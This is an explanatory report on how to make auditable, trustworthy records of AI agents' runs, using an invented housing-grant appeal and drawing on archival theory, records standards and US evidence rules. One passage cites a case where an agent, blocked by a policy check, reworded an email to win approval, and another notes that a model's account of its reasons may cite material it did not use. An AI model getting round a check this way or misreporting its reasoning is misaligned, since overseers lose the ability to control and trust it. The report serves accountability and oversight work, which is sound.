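# Trustworthy records of AI agents' decisions

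## What an AI agent leaves behind, and what makes it a record

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model reads an instruction and returns text. Some of that text is a request to outside software, such as a database query, a payment or an email. This request is called a tool call. The program around the model carries it out and passes back the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. An agent run is all the work from the instruction to the last action.

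AI agents now delete files, send messages and issue payments, so people will want to know afterwards what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, *Auditable Agents*, 2026). Auditability is the usual name for the property that makes these questions answerable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

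In an invented example, the grant case, a city housing office uses an agent to process applications for home-repair grants. A software vendor built and hosts the agent. The vendor's program sends text to a language model run by another company, the model provider, and gets income figures from a state agency's tax database. One day the agent reads an application, looks up the applicant's income, applies the office's income rule and concludes that the application should be rejected. A caseworker clicks "approve" once. The agent then rejects the application in the case system and sends a letter. The run takes 40 model calls and 12 tool calls. Eight months later the applicant appeals, saying the income figure was out of date.

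### What the run produces, and who holds it

For each model call, the vendor's program assembles a block of text, called the context, for the model to work from. The context contains the standing instructions, the application, any documents the program has retrieved and the results of the tool calls so far, and it changes during the run. The grant case therefore has 40 contexts, and the appeal may depend on what was in the one from which the model produced the rejection.

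| What the run produces | Who holds it in the grant case | What may be missing after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Housing office (the grant rule); vendor (the agent's standing prompt) | The wording in force on the day, if either has edited its text |
| Text in the context, call by call | Vendor, if its program saves it; model provider, for a time | The provider's copy, and perhaps the only full one |
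| Retrieved documents | Housing office; perhaps copies at the vendor | The version that the agent read |
| Model output | Vendor; model provider, for a time | Drafts and intermediate steps |
| Written reasoning | Model provider; vendor, as a summary or in encrypted form | Any text that a person can read |
| Tool requests and results | Vendor; the state agency, for the income query | The income figure as it stood that day |
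| The approval | Housing office or vendor, depending on whose screen it was | What the caseworker saw before clicking |
| The letter | Housing office and applicant | Probably nothing |

Some agents also leave messages exchanged with other agents and memory items carried over from earlier runs, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The model provider's copy is the most likely to have been deleted. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company, which makes the Claude models, deletes what business customers send and receive through its programming interface within 30 days by default. It keeps exchanges for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as breaking its usage policy, but a letter about a repair grant is unlikely to be flagged. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, how long data is kept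 depends largely on which interface the vendor's programmers picked. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days, stored responses for 30 days by default, and "conversations" until someone deletes them. When the appeal arrives, OpenAI might therefore still have the exchange for one vendor but not for another using the same model, because of a programming choice that probably nobody at the housing office knew about.

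Some customers arrange for the provider to keep nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company will not retain prompts or responses once it has processed a request. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies this requirement even to organisations that had zero-retention arrangements, with some exceptions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two policies, and the difference matters to customers worried about privacy. But under either policy, the provider is unlikely to still have the record when someone appeals after eight months. Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days to catch misuse, not to help resolve a customer's dispute with a member of the public.

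Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a vendor that saves everything it receives may still have no reasoning that a person can read. OpenAI does not return the text through its programming interface; customers who store nothing with the company get an encrypted version, which they can pass into later calls but cannot read. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a customer can ask for a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the raw text. By default, the newer models return an empty field and an encrypted copy.

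*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* advises developers (here the vendor) to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces", including the plans that the agent rejected. It advises deployers (here the housing office) to configure that logging for their own setting and protect the logs. The advice on reasoning traces is hard to follow in full with a model from either of these two providers, because the vendor can log a summary of the reasoning at best.

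The state agency's log of queries to the tax database, if it survives, is the one independent check on the disputed figure. The agency keeps the log for its own reasons and under its own retention rules, and neither the vendor nor the housing office can edit it.

### Telemetry, logs, traces, audit trails, records and evidence

Telemetry is the broadest of these words: data that software emits automatically about its own operation, mainly for monitoring and debugging. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such data, counts logs and traces among its forms. In OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* a log is a timestamped message, which need not belong to any particular request. A line that reads "letter sent, 14:02" may leave open whose letter it was. A trace removes that doubt by linking the timed entries for one run, and each entry is a span. If the vendor's software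 emits one span per call, the grant case yields a single trace with 52 spans beneath a "root" span for the whole run. (OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies standard names for the spans peculiar to agents.)

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists several official definitions of *audit trail*. The most demanding requires a chronological record of system activities that is sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from start to result. A trace without the approval click doesn't meet this definition, however many spans it has. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says the trail should also be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, and should link technical events to the people who owned, approved or waived them. It also says the trail should work with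 partial information, since no single organisation controls a language model from training to use.

Security engineers and archivists use the word "record" differently. NIST's *audit log* applies it both to a whole log and to each entry in it. Archivists use it more narrowly, for information that someone made or received in the course of an activity and kept as evidence of it. InterPARES's *Definition of Electronic Records in the Public Sector*, from an international research project on preserving digital records, requires that a person or organisation set the document aside for further action or reference. The vendor's trace, stored on a server, therefore becomes the housing office's record of the decision only if someone puts it with the case, and archivists set further conditions on how this is done.

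US federal law draws a similar line. The statute covers recorded information that an agency makes or receives, and that it preserves or ought to preserve, as evidence of its activities or for the value of the data. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies this definition to AI. Its main point is in the title of an August 2026 report on it, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). For example, an audit trail of everything employees do on an agency's AI platform is not a federal record merely because the agency keeps it. If the security department suspects an employee, copies that person's entries and uses them in an investigation, those entries become a federal record, although their text is unchanged. The guidance adds that an agency has not necessarily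 "received" text that merely sits on an outside platform. A city office answers to state and local law, not this guidance, but it faces the same difficulty because its suppliers hold so much of the inventory.

Any of these things can serve as evidence when the applicant or the office offers it to establish a disputed fact. A stray log line may do this as well as a formal record if the body hearing the appeal accepts it. Research on agents also uses the word in a second sense. Wang and colleagues use it to mean content that can support or contradict a claim, so the tax figure is evidence for "this household earns too much". The log entry that shows the figure arriving is evidence, in the legal sense, that the agent received it.

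### What the appeal asks

The applicant has one complaint, but the person who hears the appeal has several separate things to find out.

The tool calls and their results show what the agent did, provided that someone kept their content. Nian and colleagues describe an audit log that shows a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. In the grant case, a log like that would prove that an income lookup took place but would not include the disputed figure.

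A fresh lookup will not establish what information the agent had. If the state agency has since corrected the applicant's income, its database now shows a figure the agent never saw. Only a saved context or tool result can show whether the agent received a wrong figure or misread a right one, and the remedy may differ.

It is harder to establish why the agent rejected the claim. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what supports it. A log can show that the income figure reached the model. To learn whether the figure influenced the rejection, someone has to find out what the model would have done without it, for instance by running the step again with the figure removed. A person can compare the figure with the rule to judge whether it justifies the rejection. The figure might justify the rejection without having influenced it, for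 example if an old note in the file drove the decision instead. Wang and colleagues class a model's written account of what influenced it as "declared", their term for self-report and the weakest of their categories, because a model may cite a passage that it did not use.

It may also be unclear who authorised the rejection. The office decided to let an agent handle applications, and a caseworker clicked once. The click alone shows only that someone with that login pressed a button, not what was on the screen or whether this was the agent's first attempt. Nian and colleagues report that current traces often leave out approvals and retries. In their example, a policy check blocked an agent's first email, and the agent then got human approval for a reworded one. An auditor who sees only the database query and the sent email cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent got around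 a rule.

The last question is whether the file has changed since the decision, and two cryptographic tools help answer it. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public algorithm computes from a file of any length. According to NIST's *Hash Functions*, finding two different inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible. If the office gives an outsider the case file's hash on the day of the decision, anyone can recompute it from the file eight months later, and a different value means the file has changed. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key attaches to a file. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the file and that nobody modified it afterwards. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also use the signature to prove to a third party who signed, which is useful in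 an appeal where neither side trusts the other.

Neither tool shows whether the content was right to begin with, so a correctly signed file can still hold the wrong income. But without them, a reader has to trust whoever holds the trace, which in the grant case is the office whose decision is under appeal, or its supplier. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence or signing in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed.

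*Auditable Agents* gives a list of auditors' questions close to this one, but with whether the run complied with policy in place of the applicant's question of why. Compliance is easier to establish, because anyone can check a rule such as "no rejection without prior approval" against the log without having to explain the model's decision. But the log needs a field for approvals. Nian and colleagues show that without one, the question is undecidable no matter how many events the log holds.

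### Five views of a trustworthy record

Five groups each have a settled view of what makes a record trustworthy. Archivists look at how an organisation made the record and how it has kept it since. Courts ask whether the party offering an item can show that it is what that party claims, and whether the other side has a fair chance to challenge it. Public-records bodies ask whether an agency kept what the law requires, for as long as the law requires. Security engineers want any later change to be detectable, for example by chaining hashes so that an edit to one entry breaks the links after it. Builders of monitoring tools want a trace detailed enough for an engineer to follow the run and find the fault. The groups disagree about how much of a run the record must include, from only the actions and approvals to every context and result, and about whether an agent's own account of its reasons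 counts as evidence of what those reasons were.

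## The archivists' view: trust comes from how a record is made and kept

Archivists take their tests from diplomatics, the study of how people create documents and how to prove them genuine. Diplomatists began with medieval charters. They examined the ink, lettering, layout and seals, and asked who had issued the charter, to whom and with what authority. Luciana Duranti of the University of British Columbia brought these methods to North American archivists in a series of articles between 1989 and 1992. She then applied them to electronic systems, first in a project with the US Department of Defense and from 1999 in InterPARES, whose current phase is about AI.

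In this theory, a digital object must meet several conditions to count as a record. *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) lists a fixed form, unchanging content, an identifiable administrative context, an author, a writer, an addressee and a part in some action. The object also needs an explicit link to the other records of the same activity, which archivists call the archival bond. The bond begins when someone files the record, and it is often just a file number. In the grant case, it would link the income figure to the application, the approval and the letter. Without it, a reader would know only that the figure described some household's income.

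### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Duranti, in *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records*, separates three qualities that people often conflate in ordinary speech. Reliability is a record's trustworthiness as a statement of fact. It depends on how complete the record's form is and how much control the organisation had over the way it was made, including control over its author. The author must have both the authority and the capacity to issue that particular record (Duranti, 2001, *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*). Accuracy is the exactness and correctness of the content. Authenticity is trustworthiness as a record, meaning that the record is what it purports to be and has not been tampered with or corrupted.

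Authenticity has two parts, identity and integrity. Identity is the set of attributes that distinguish the record from others, such as its author, addressee, date and subject. A record has integrity if it is whole and unaltered in its essential respects.

A record can lack any one of the three qualities and still have the other two. Suppose a clerk at the state agency once typed an applicant's income as 58,000 instead of 38,000. The agent looks up the figure as the rules require, the caseworker approves the rejection, the file is complete, and nobody alters it afterwards. The record of the rejection is reliable and authentic, but its income figure is wrong.

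Now suppose the figure is right, but the office never specified who may reject an application or what the file must contain, and the agent sent the letter before anyone approved it. The letter is genuine and its content is correct, but it is poor proof that the office properly decided the case.

In a third version, the decision and the file were both sound, but the vendor later lost the application numbers when it moved its old traces to cheaper storage. Each entry is still as correct as when it was written, but nobody can show which household it concerns, so it has lost its identity and therefore its authenticity.

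Weak record-keeping procedures can make it permanently impossible to tell whether a record was tampered with. In 1996 a Canadian commission of inquiry into the army's deployment to Somalia asked for the logs of the National Defence Operations Centre, a database of messages from forces abroad. As Duranti recounts, the commission found empty entries, missing serial numbers and duplicate serial numbers. Investigators could not show that anyone had tampered with the logs, but they could not rule it out because the centre had no standard procedure for the log, its security didn't work, nobody audited the system, and staff tended to bypass it because it was awkward to use. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record, either for themselves or for later researchers.

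Better protection against editing would have exposed a deleted entry, but not a message that the duty officer never logged. In archivists' terms, integrity does not make up for missing reliability. The same gap exists for agents. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues that an intact log may still be incomplete, and that if the party under audit is its only author, the log cannot be used to prove that nothing is missing.

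### Why electronic records need evidence

Archivists and courts have long presumed a record authentic if the organisation that made it relies on it in the ordinary course of business. An office that uses its own ledger to pay grants has good reason to keep it accurate. *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) describes a related argument by Hilary Jenkinson, an early archival theorist, that records were impartial because the people who made them were doing their work and did not have later readers in mind.

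Unbroken custody was enough to support the presumption of authenticity for paper records. A ledger that had stayed in the office's own strongroom was probably the same ledger. Duranti and Rogers (2019) explain in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on records in the cloud, that saving a digital record splits it into components and opening it builds a copy from them. They conclude that people can preserve only the ability to reproduce a digital record, not the record itself. Something can go wrong each time it is reproduced, even if the stored data were well protected. InterPARES therefore kept the presumption but asked for evidence to support it, covering the record from when someone sets it aside to when someone else reads it.

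MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust II* reports the findings of the InterPARES task force on authenticity, which she chaired. The task force treated an electronic record as intact if the message it was meant to communicate had not changed, even if the stored bits had. An authentic copy of an email may need to keep only the text, names and dates, while a copy of a map must also keep its colours. A hash check cannot distinguish a harmless conversion to a new file format from tampering.

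The old presumption gives little reason to trust an agent's trace, because neither the housing office nor the vendor depends on the trace being right in the way that an office depends on its ledger. The housing office relies on its case system every day, but it may never open the vendor's trace, and the vendor probably opens it only when something breaks.

### The eight benchmark requirements

The task force studied working systems in four rounds, including databases of student records, patents and securities transactions. Most of the organisations protected their records with general measures such as passwords, user profiles, audit trails and backups. They worried more about integrity than about identity, and many systems did not record the archival bond. From these studies and the earlier theory, the task force drew up eight "benchmark" requirements for whoever creates the records. The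 more of these requirements an organisation meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger the presumption of authenticity, though authenticity is judged as probable rather than certain.

The first requirement (A.1) is about information, and the other seven are about procedure. A.1 requires certain facts to be explicit and inseparably linked to every record. The facts that establish a record's identity are the names of the people involved, the action or matter, the dates, the archival bond and any attachments. Those that establish its integrity are the office handling the matter, the office responsible for keeping the official record, any annotations, and any technical changes made since. These facts can be kept in a separate profile, as long as it stays with the record.

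Most logs don't record dates carefully enough. The task force distinguishes the date written in the record from the times at which the record left the sender, reached the addressee and entered the official file. In the grant case, the most important date is when the state agency last updated the income figure, because the applicant's complaint is that the figure was out of date. A single timestamp for the lookup would omit that date.

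A.2, on access privileges, requires the organisation to decide who may create, change, annotate, move or destroy records, and the system to enforce those decisions. Enforcement includes keeping an audit trail of everything an officer does to a record, except perhaps viewing it. The housing office could easily meet this requirement for its own case system, but for the trace it would have to know which of the vendor's engineers can edit or delete entries, and whether the agent can.

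A.3 requires procedures to prevent, discover and correct loss or corruption. MacNeil describes regular backups and a log of every change since the last backup, so that staff can rebuild the files after a failure. An office that relies on the model provider's copy has no such procedure, since the provider may delete that copy long before anyone appeals.

A.4 covers ageing media and changing technology. Eight months is a short time to an archivist, but a vendor can replace its tracing tool in that time. If the old traces stay in a format that the new tool can't open, or lose fields during the transfer, the requirement has not been met.

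Under A.5, the organisation should specify the documentary form for each procedure, meaning the elements that a given kind of record must contain. Individual officers do not choose the form, and by extension the agent should not either.

A.6 applies where the law or the organisation's own needs call for authentication. Authentication here means a declaration, made at one point in time, that a record is authentic. (In court, the word refers to the threshold an item must pass as evidence.) The organisation must specify which records need the declaration, who makes it and how. The task force compared a digital signature to a medieval seal. A digital signature can support such a declaration, but it does not keep a record authentic over the years and as technology changes.

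A.7 requires the organisation to have a way of identifying the authoritative copy when there are several. In the grant case, the vendor, the model provider and the state agency could easily each hold their own account of the same lookup. If the accounts disagree and nobody has designated an authoritative one, the person hearing the appeal has to work out which to believe.

A.8 concerns the documentation that must leave a system with its records. MacNeil's example is a distribution list that changed over the years. Each message has to carry the version of the list in force when it was sent. The housing office has the same problem with its income rule and the agent's standing prompt. An export that pairs last year's decisions with this year's prompt would mislead its readers.

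If the office meets too few of these requirements for its records to be presumed authentic, someone can still verify them case by case, which is slower. They can compare a record with copies kept elsewhere, check it against a register of incoming and outgoing letters, study the audit trails or consult a trusted third party. The state agency's query log would be useful for this. Once an archive takes over the records, it must meet every requirement in a stricter "baseline" set. It must control transfer and copying, document each reproduction and its effects, and describe how the records have changed since they were created.

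### The four properties in ISO 15489

ISO 15489, the international standard for managing records, gives a shorter list. It names four characteristics of an authoritative record:

- Authenticity: the record is what it purports to be, and the person who purportedly created or sent it did so, at the purported time.
- Reliability: a reader can trust the content as a full and accurate representation of what it attests to.
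- Integrity: the record is complete and unaltered.
- Usability: people can find it, retrieve it, present it and interpret it.

InterPARES treats integrity as part of authenticity, while the standard lists it separately. The standard also counts accuracy as part of reliability, but Duranti distinguishes them. Her distinction suits the grant case better, because the appeal is about a figure that may have been wrong even though everyone followed the procedure. The two schemes conflict little in substance, since the task force compared its requirements with a draft of the standard and found counterparts for most of them.

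Under the standard, a reliable record should also be made at the time of the event or soon after, by people with direct knowledge of the facts or by systems in routine use for that business. A log entry that the vendor's software writes as the income figure arrives would meet these conditions, unlike a summary that a model composes eight months later, when the appeal comes in.

Usability is the main addition, and records of agent runs need it. The vendor's encrypted copy of the model's reasoning may be genuine and intact but still be of no use to anyone at the appeal. A trace of 52 spans that only the vendor's engineers can interpret is little more use to a caseworker preparing for it.

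### Who wrote the letter?

Requirement A.1 begins with names, and the definitions are exact.

| Role | Who fills it, according to InterPARES | The rejection letter |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The person entitled and able to issue the record, or on whose behalf or orders someone else issues it | The housing office |
| Writer | The person with authority and capacity to articulate the content | Unclear: the model produced the words |
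| Originator | The person assigned the electronic address that the record comes from | The housing office, or the vendor if the agent sends from the vendor's account |
| Addressee | The person for whom the record is intended | The applicant |

In each row, "person" means a human being or a body that the law treats as one, such as a company or a city. An AI agent is neither. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, concludes that under existing frameworks an AI system is not the author responsible for the actions a record documents, and that it would take legislation to make it one.

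The theory offers a way to fill the empty cell. In *Providing Grounds for Trust*, MacNeil notes that author, writer and addressee are conceptual roles and that one person may fill all three. The housing office could therefore be both author and writer, as it presumably is when it sends a printed form letter. The applicant would then have someone to hold responsible, but the record would read the same whether a caseworker or the agent had drafted the letter, and that difference matters to the appeal. A useful log needs to name the legal writer and, in a separate field, the software that produced the words and its version.

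The caseworker fits none of the four roles. Her click comes closest to an attestation, the diplomatists' word for the validation of a record by someone who took part in issuing it. An attestation in a paper file appears on the document it validates, whereas a click can be separated from the document unless the log links the approval to the exact text on the screen.

A complete form for the letter would start with the elements MacNeil lists for any record: the names of the office and the applicant, the date, the place of origin, the subject, the decision, the writer's name and the attestation. Filing adds annotations such as the time of sending and the classification code. An attachment counts as part of the record even when it is stored separately, so the income figure and the version of the rule that the agent applied belong in the record too.

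How much more is needed depends on the procedure. The task force tried to work out which elements each type of record must have, but gave up because, as MacNeil admits, the answer varied too much from one institution to the next. The office will have to write its own form, since it can't copy one from the builders of agents either. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what to record about an agent's run.

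### A controlled procedure when the agent chooses the steps

Reliability depends on the completeness of a record's form and on control over how the record is made. Duranti describes that control in terms of a workflow. The organisation breaks each business procedure into phases and each phase into actions. For every action, it decides which records staff must use, which they must make, and who makes them. The system then presents each task only to the person competent to do it and prompts for the right record at the right time.

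A scripted program could follow this exactly. An agent chooses each step as it works, so nobody can specify in advance that call 17 will be the income lookup. One application may need four tool calls and another twelve. The agent's steps could be scripted, but then there would be little reason to use an agent.

The office can still control some points that every run must pass. It can configure the case system to block a rejection unless the file already contains an income figure with its source and date, the rule in force, and an approval of the rejection's exact text. The agent can take any route to that point. This preserves what Duranti wanted from the workflow when the decision takes effect, but not during the earlier steps.

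For those earlier steps, the record has to describe the run instead of prescribing it. *K-Dense BYOK* shows one way to do this, with a recorder that writes a line for each action. The line gives the tool, the inputs, the time, the run, the model in use and the files that the action read or wrote, along with a fingerprint of their contents. The agent does not control the recorder, so the same rule produces every line whatever the agent decides to do. This partly meets the archivists' standard of a controlled procedure.

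Competence, which consists of authority and capacity, is harder to apply to an agent. A caseworker's job description, grade and perhaps training record document both. For the agent, authority would mean a decision by the office that this agent may prepare rejections of this kind, and capacity would mean test results for the version that ran. Even a detailed trace doesn't include that decision or those results, because they came before the run.

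### The objection from human authors and fixed documents

Diplomatics developed through the study of documents that people wrote once and then left alone. An obvious objection is that it hardly applies to software that acts without a human author, inside systems whose contents keep changing.

InterPARES found half of this problem twenty years before language-model agents. When its task force compared working systems with its definition of a record, a surprisingly large number did not seem to contain any records, mostly because their contents were never fixed. For Duranti, the most significant finding of the case studies was that most large databases used in government administration could not serve accountability. She blamed the systems, while MacNeil put some of the blame on the theory, which she thought was still rooted in a very traditional idea of a record. MacNeil suggested focusing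 less on whether a record is unchangeable and more on whether the system tracks its changes, and she accepted that archivists would have to choose which changes to keep and defend that choice.

Agents are less of a problem here than they seem. An agent's context changes from call to call, but the vendor's program can save the exact text it sends each time. A tool result doesn't change once it has arrived. The tax database, the prompt, the rule and the model behind the interface are outside the run and keep changing. MacNeil's advice applies to them reasonably well, and saving a dated copy at the time of use solves much of the problem.

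Cameron and colleagues also find the assumption of a human author in ISO 23081, the standard for metadata about records. The standard calls for metadata about the record, the business rules and mandates, the agents, the business activities and the records-management processes. "Agents" here means people or organisations. An AI system could plausibly be classed as an agent, an activity or a process, and the standard was not designed to determine which. Cameron and colleagues quote Jenny Bunn, who asks what evidence of a transaction will look like, and "what will the record be", when AI agents carry out part of the business.

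Jenkinson's impartiality is also harder to achieve. A clerk's file was a by-product of the work, but opaque software leaves no comparable by-product unless somebody designs one, and whoever designs it has later readers in mind. Cameron and colleagues leave open what impartiality could mean then. It may have to come from rules set before anyone knows which decisions will be disputed.

### The reply: paradata

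The archivists' main answer is to record the process as well as the product. InterPARES defines paradata as information about the procedures and tools used to create and process information, and about the people who carried out the procedures. The word came from survey research, where in the late 1990s the sociologist Mick Couper saw that the keystrokes and cursor movements a survey program captured could help researchers judge both the answers and the questionnaire.

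Paradata overlaps with metadata, which is data about other data. Cameron and colleagues treat paradata as a kind of metadata defined by its purpose. For example, a prompt's version number is ordinary metadata when an engineer uses it to find a file, but it is paradata when someone uses it to learn how a rejection came about.

Duranti divides paradata into technical and organisational kinds. Technical paradata includes the model chosen, its test results, its version and the logs it generates. Organisational paradata includes AI policies, impact assessments, staff training and the plan for putting the system into use. The missing evidence of the agent's competence would belong in this paradata. Norman Mooradian, whose work Cameron and colleagues discuss, proposes a similar "AI record", made up of an assessment of risks and benefits, documentation of the system's design and testing, and the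 path taken to each decision. The housing office could prepare the first two before it receives any applications.

For systems in which people and AI share control, Duranti sorts the operational records by the parts of a control loop: what the system sensed, how its controller processed that, what it did and what effect followed. In the grant case, these would be the tool results, the contexts and settings, the tool calls, and the case system's confirmation that the status had changed. A plain list of events would miss the relations between data points, which she says hold more of the crucial information than the points themselves. This is close to the old idea of the archival bond. Such a list would also miss the handovers between person and machine, and she says the log should record each one with the reason for it.

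The second point matters most for responsibility. Cameron, Hamidzadeh and colleagues argue in *Preserving paradata for accountability of semi-autonomous AI agents in dynamic environments* that fine-grained paradata is needed to separate what the human did from what the system did. They surveyed self-driving vehicles, systems that target online content, mixed-reality tools for surgery and digital models of airport facilities. An office agent works more slowly than any of these and mostly in text, so its handovers should be easier to capture.

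Government requirements do not yet specify which records to keep. In *Navigating accountability*, Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025) compared laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the USA, Canada and Singapore. The texts clearly describe activities that imply making and preserving records, but the researchers found it difficult to identify the specific documents that would together provide sufficient evidence of accountable use of AI. They suggest that work on paradata can help identify these documents.

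Paradata is a good but partial answer to the objection. It gives archivists a place to record the agent's part in the work, which the older forms lacked, but it sets no standard for how much information is enough. Isto Huvila, an information scientist, has described a "utopian" complete set of paradata that would let a reader follow every action and decision in minute detail, and no office will keep that. Some people also doubt that the term is needed. In the field of digital heritage, Mark Mudge called the difference between paradata and metadata a distinction without a difference, and preferred the term "provenance". The label matters little for testing a log, as long as the information is there.

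Paradata also does not settle who is accountable for the decision. An InterPARES team studying the digital model of a university's buildings found many systems that were connected but not integrated. Each operator had authority over its own system, but no governance structure covered the whole. Duranti asks who is accountable for preserving such records. The housing office, its vendor, the model provider and the state agency are in much the same position. Better logging by each of them would not by itself put anyone in charge of the file.

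### Whose record is it? The dispute over provenance

To archivists, a record's provenance is who or what made it, in which activity, and who has held it since. In the nineteenth century, French and Dutch archivists turned provenance into a rule for arranging archives. Archives should keep each creator's records together, separate from anyone else's, and in the order the creator gave them, because a record draws much of its meaning from the records around it.

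People who build AI agents usually use "provenance" more narrowly, to mean the history of a single item or action. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Decision provenance identifies the authority and the accepted facts that governed an action, as distinct from material the agent only retrieved. Execution provenance links each obligation to evidence of completion that others can check. Change provenance shows which earlier decisions depended on a fact or rule that has since been replaced. The housing office could use it to find every rejection based on an income figure the agency later corrected.

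The paper also reports a test of an ordinary retrieval system and a governed one, using documents written for the purpose. Both selected every expected action, but they differed in whether they cited records that did not govern that action. The test is artificial, but it illustrates the archivists' distinction between accuracy and reliability, since a correct answer is weak evidence that the records cited for it are the right ones.

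The traditional rule is hard to apply in the grant case because it assumes that a record has one creator. The vendor's software made the trace, so the rule, strictly applied, places it among the vendor's records, next to debugging data for other customers. But the trace documents a decision by the housing office. Filing it with the case keeps it with the related records but attributes it to the wrong creator.

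Several archivists rejected the idea of a single, fixed origin well before this. Tom Nesmith's example was a fur trader's journal, written on birchbark in 1802–03. The old rule would assign it to the trader or to his employer, the North West Company. Nesmith argued that its provenance also includes the Aboriginal practice of writing on birchbark, the trader's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal and the editors who published it. Verne Harris stressed what was missing from South Africa's apartheid-era archives. Officials destroyed records and archivists kept only some of the rest, so researchers see "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver" of what happened.

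Both criticisms also apply to records of AI agents' decisions. The people who shaped the rejection include the vendor's prompt writers, the staff who trained the model, the clerks who keep the tax database and the programmer who decided which fields the tracing tool would save. The programmer's choice is the kind of selection Harris had in mind, and archivists usually have no part in it.

This view of provenance sets no clear limit on who counts as a contributor, though, and an applicant needs to know whom to appeal against. A workable log can name one accountable author for each action and also record the other contributors, including whoever decided what not to keep.

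### Criteria for a log

The InterPARES requirements, ISO 15489 and the work on paradata together give twelve criteria. The log of an agent run meets them if:

1. Each action has a named organisation that answers for it, and the log separately names the software that produced the content, the account it used and the recipient.
2. Each entry states what was done and in which matter, with separate times for making, sending, receiving and filing wherever these differ.
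3. Each entry carries an identifier that ties it to the case and to the rest of the run, and the identifier survives export to another system.
4. The documents and tool results that the agent used are attached, in the version that it received.
5. The organisation has decided in advance what the record of each kind of action must contain, so that a reader can see when something is missing.
6. Fixed rules determine when an entry is made, and the system writes it at the time of the event, whatever the agent chooses to do.
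7. The log shows who gave the agent authority to act, who approved what, the exact content they approved, and each point at which control passed between a person and the agent.
8. The versions of the model, prompt, rules and tools in force that day are on record, with evidence that someone tested the agent for this work.
9. A reader can check important facts in the log against a source that neither the agent nor its operator controls.
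10. Only named people or systems can add, change or delete entries, and every change after filing leaves a visible mark.
11. One copy is the official one, a named office is responsible for it, and it is protected against loss and changes of technology for as long as anyone may need it.
12. A person who did not build the system can find the record, open it and understand it.

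## The courts' view: a record must be authenticated and open to challenge

A court has no overall test for a good record. The party that wants to use an item must get it past several specific objections, and the other side can still attack whatever gets past them in front of the judge or jury. Suppose the applicant loses the appeal and sues the city in a US federal court, claiming that it refused the grant without due process of law. The city offers the vendor's log to prove that the agent looked up the income, that the figure was over the limit and that a caseworker approved the rejection. (The appeal itself would probably be more relaxed, because administrative hearings often don't follow the formal rules of evidence.)

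### Relevance and authentication

Relevance is easy to show. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an item is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The entry for the income lookup makes it more probable that the agent had a figure for this household, whether or not the figure was right. Under Rule 403, a judge can still exclude relevant material if the confusion or delay it would cause substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A judge might therefore tell the city to pick out the entries that matter instead of taking the jury through 40 contexts. The applicant would then want the full log to check what the city had left out.

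To authenticate a log under Rule 901(a), the party offering it must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the log genuine. This standard is lower than the usual one. On most preliminary questions, the party must persuade the judge that the necessary fact is more likely than not true, as Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, written for the committee that drafts changes to the rules.

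How much the city has to prove depends on what it claims the log is. If it claims only that the log is the trace the vendor's software wrote for this application, an engineer who knows the system and retrieved the file could probably support that. If it claims that the log shows everything the agent did, the engineer also has to explain what the software does not save. A careful lawyer will make the smaller claim, so a court can accept a log as authentic even if it omits the approval or the text of the tool results.

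Rule 901(b) gives examples of how to authenticate an item. Under 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what the party claims. Under 901(b)(4), distinctive characteristics can also be enough, and here the application number and a time that matches the letter would help. Rule 901(b)(9) looks like the best fit for a log. It allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result.

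Courts seem to discuss Rule 901(b)(9) less often than one might expect. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, reports that a search of two legal databases found 19 federal opinions on the rule from 1 January 2020 to 1 April 2026, 12 civil and seven criminal. The court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two. Otherwise, the court named the rule as a suitable method of authentication, or the opponent cited it, often to argue that the other side should have used it.

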